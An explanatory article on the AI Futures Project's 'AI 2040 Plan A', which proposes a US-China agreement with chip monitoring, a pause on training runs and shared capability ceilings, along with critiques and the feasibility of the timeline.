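*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes something in between. It sets out a scenario called Plan A, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, a US president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs, probably by letting monitored chips run only existing models, and the long negotiations follow. Development later resumes under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, growth in AI's mental abilities then pauses almost completely in around 2035, when AI matches the top human experts at almost all tasks.

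Pausing before negotiating shortens the activation lag, because the halt does not have to wait for years of talks. By 2035 the monitoring would have run for about six years, so the second pause would need little more than an order. The plan would also lengthen the warning time. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

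The first pause is the hardest part. If the monitoring equipment needs one to two years of work, that work has to start by about 2027 for the equipment to be ready in 2029. Friedman writes that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. If he is right, takeoff could begin before the deal does. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

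The plan also leaves some bargaining until after a danger appears. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, explains that each country would see all of the other's AI research, then discuss anything it disliked and perhaps agree to ban it. Full transparency would make dangers much easier to notice, but the countries might still fail to agree on a halt. The METR employee thinks governments will more likely have to settle for a narrower system based on outside auditors.

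Others think Plan A would let research continue for too long. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that limits on giant data centres won't prevent extinction if researchers can still publish better algorithms, since someone may find one that runs on modest hardware. Another participant replied that the plan is also meant to slow algorithmic progress. The project also describes a much longer stop, Plan S, which one of the scenario's authors conceded "might even be better".

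The case against a very long halt is that it might collapse. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects governments to find about 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. On those figures, a halt would give governments a decade or so, and they need a plan for using it.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind, telling 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. This would let the 54 months of domestic work start without an agreement with China. Congress could pass a statute that requires reporting and inspections immediately but doesn't require a halt until China accepts one too.
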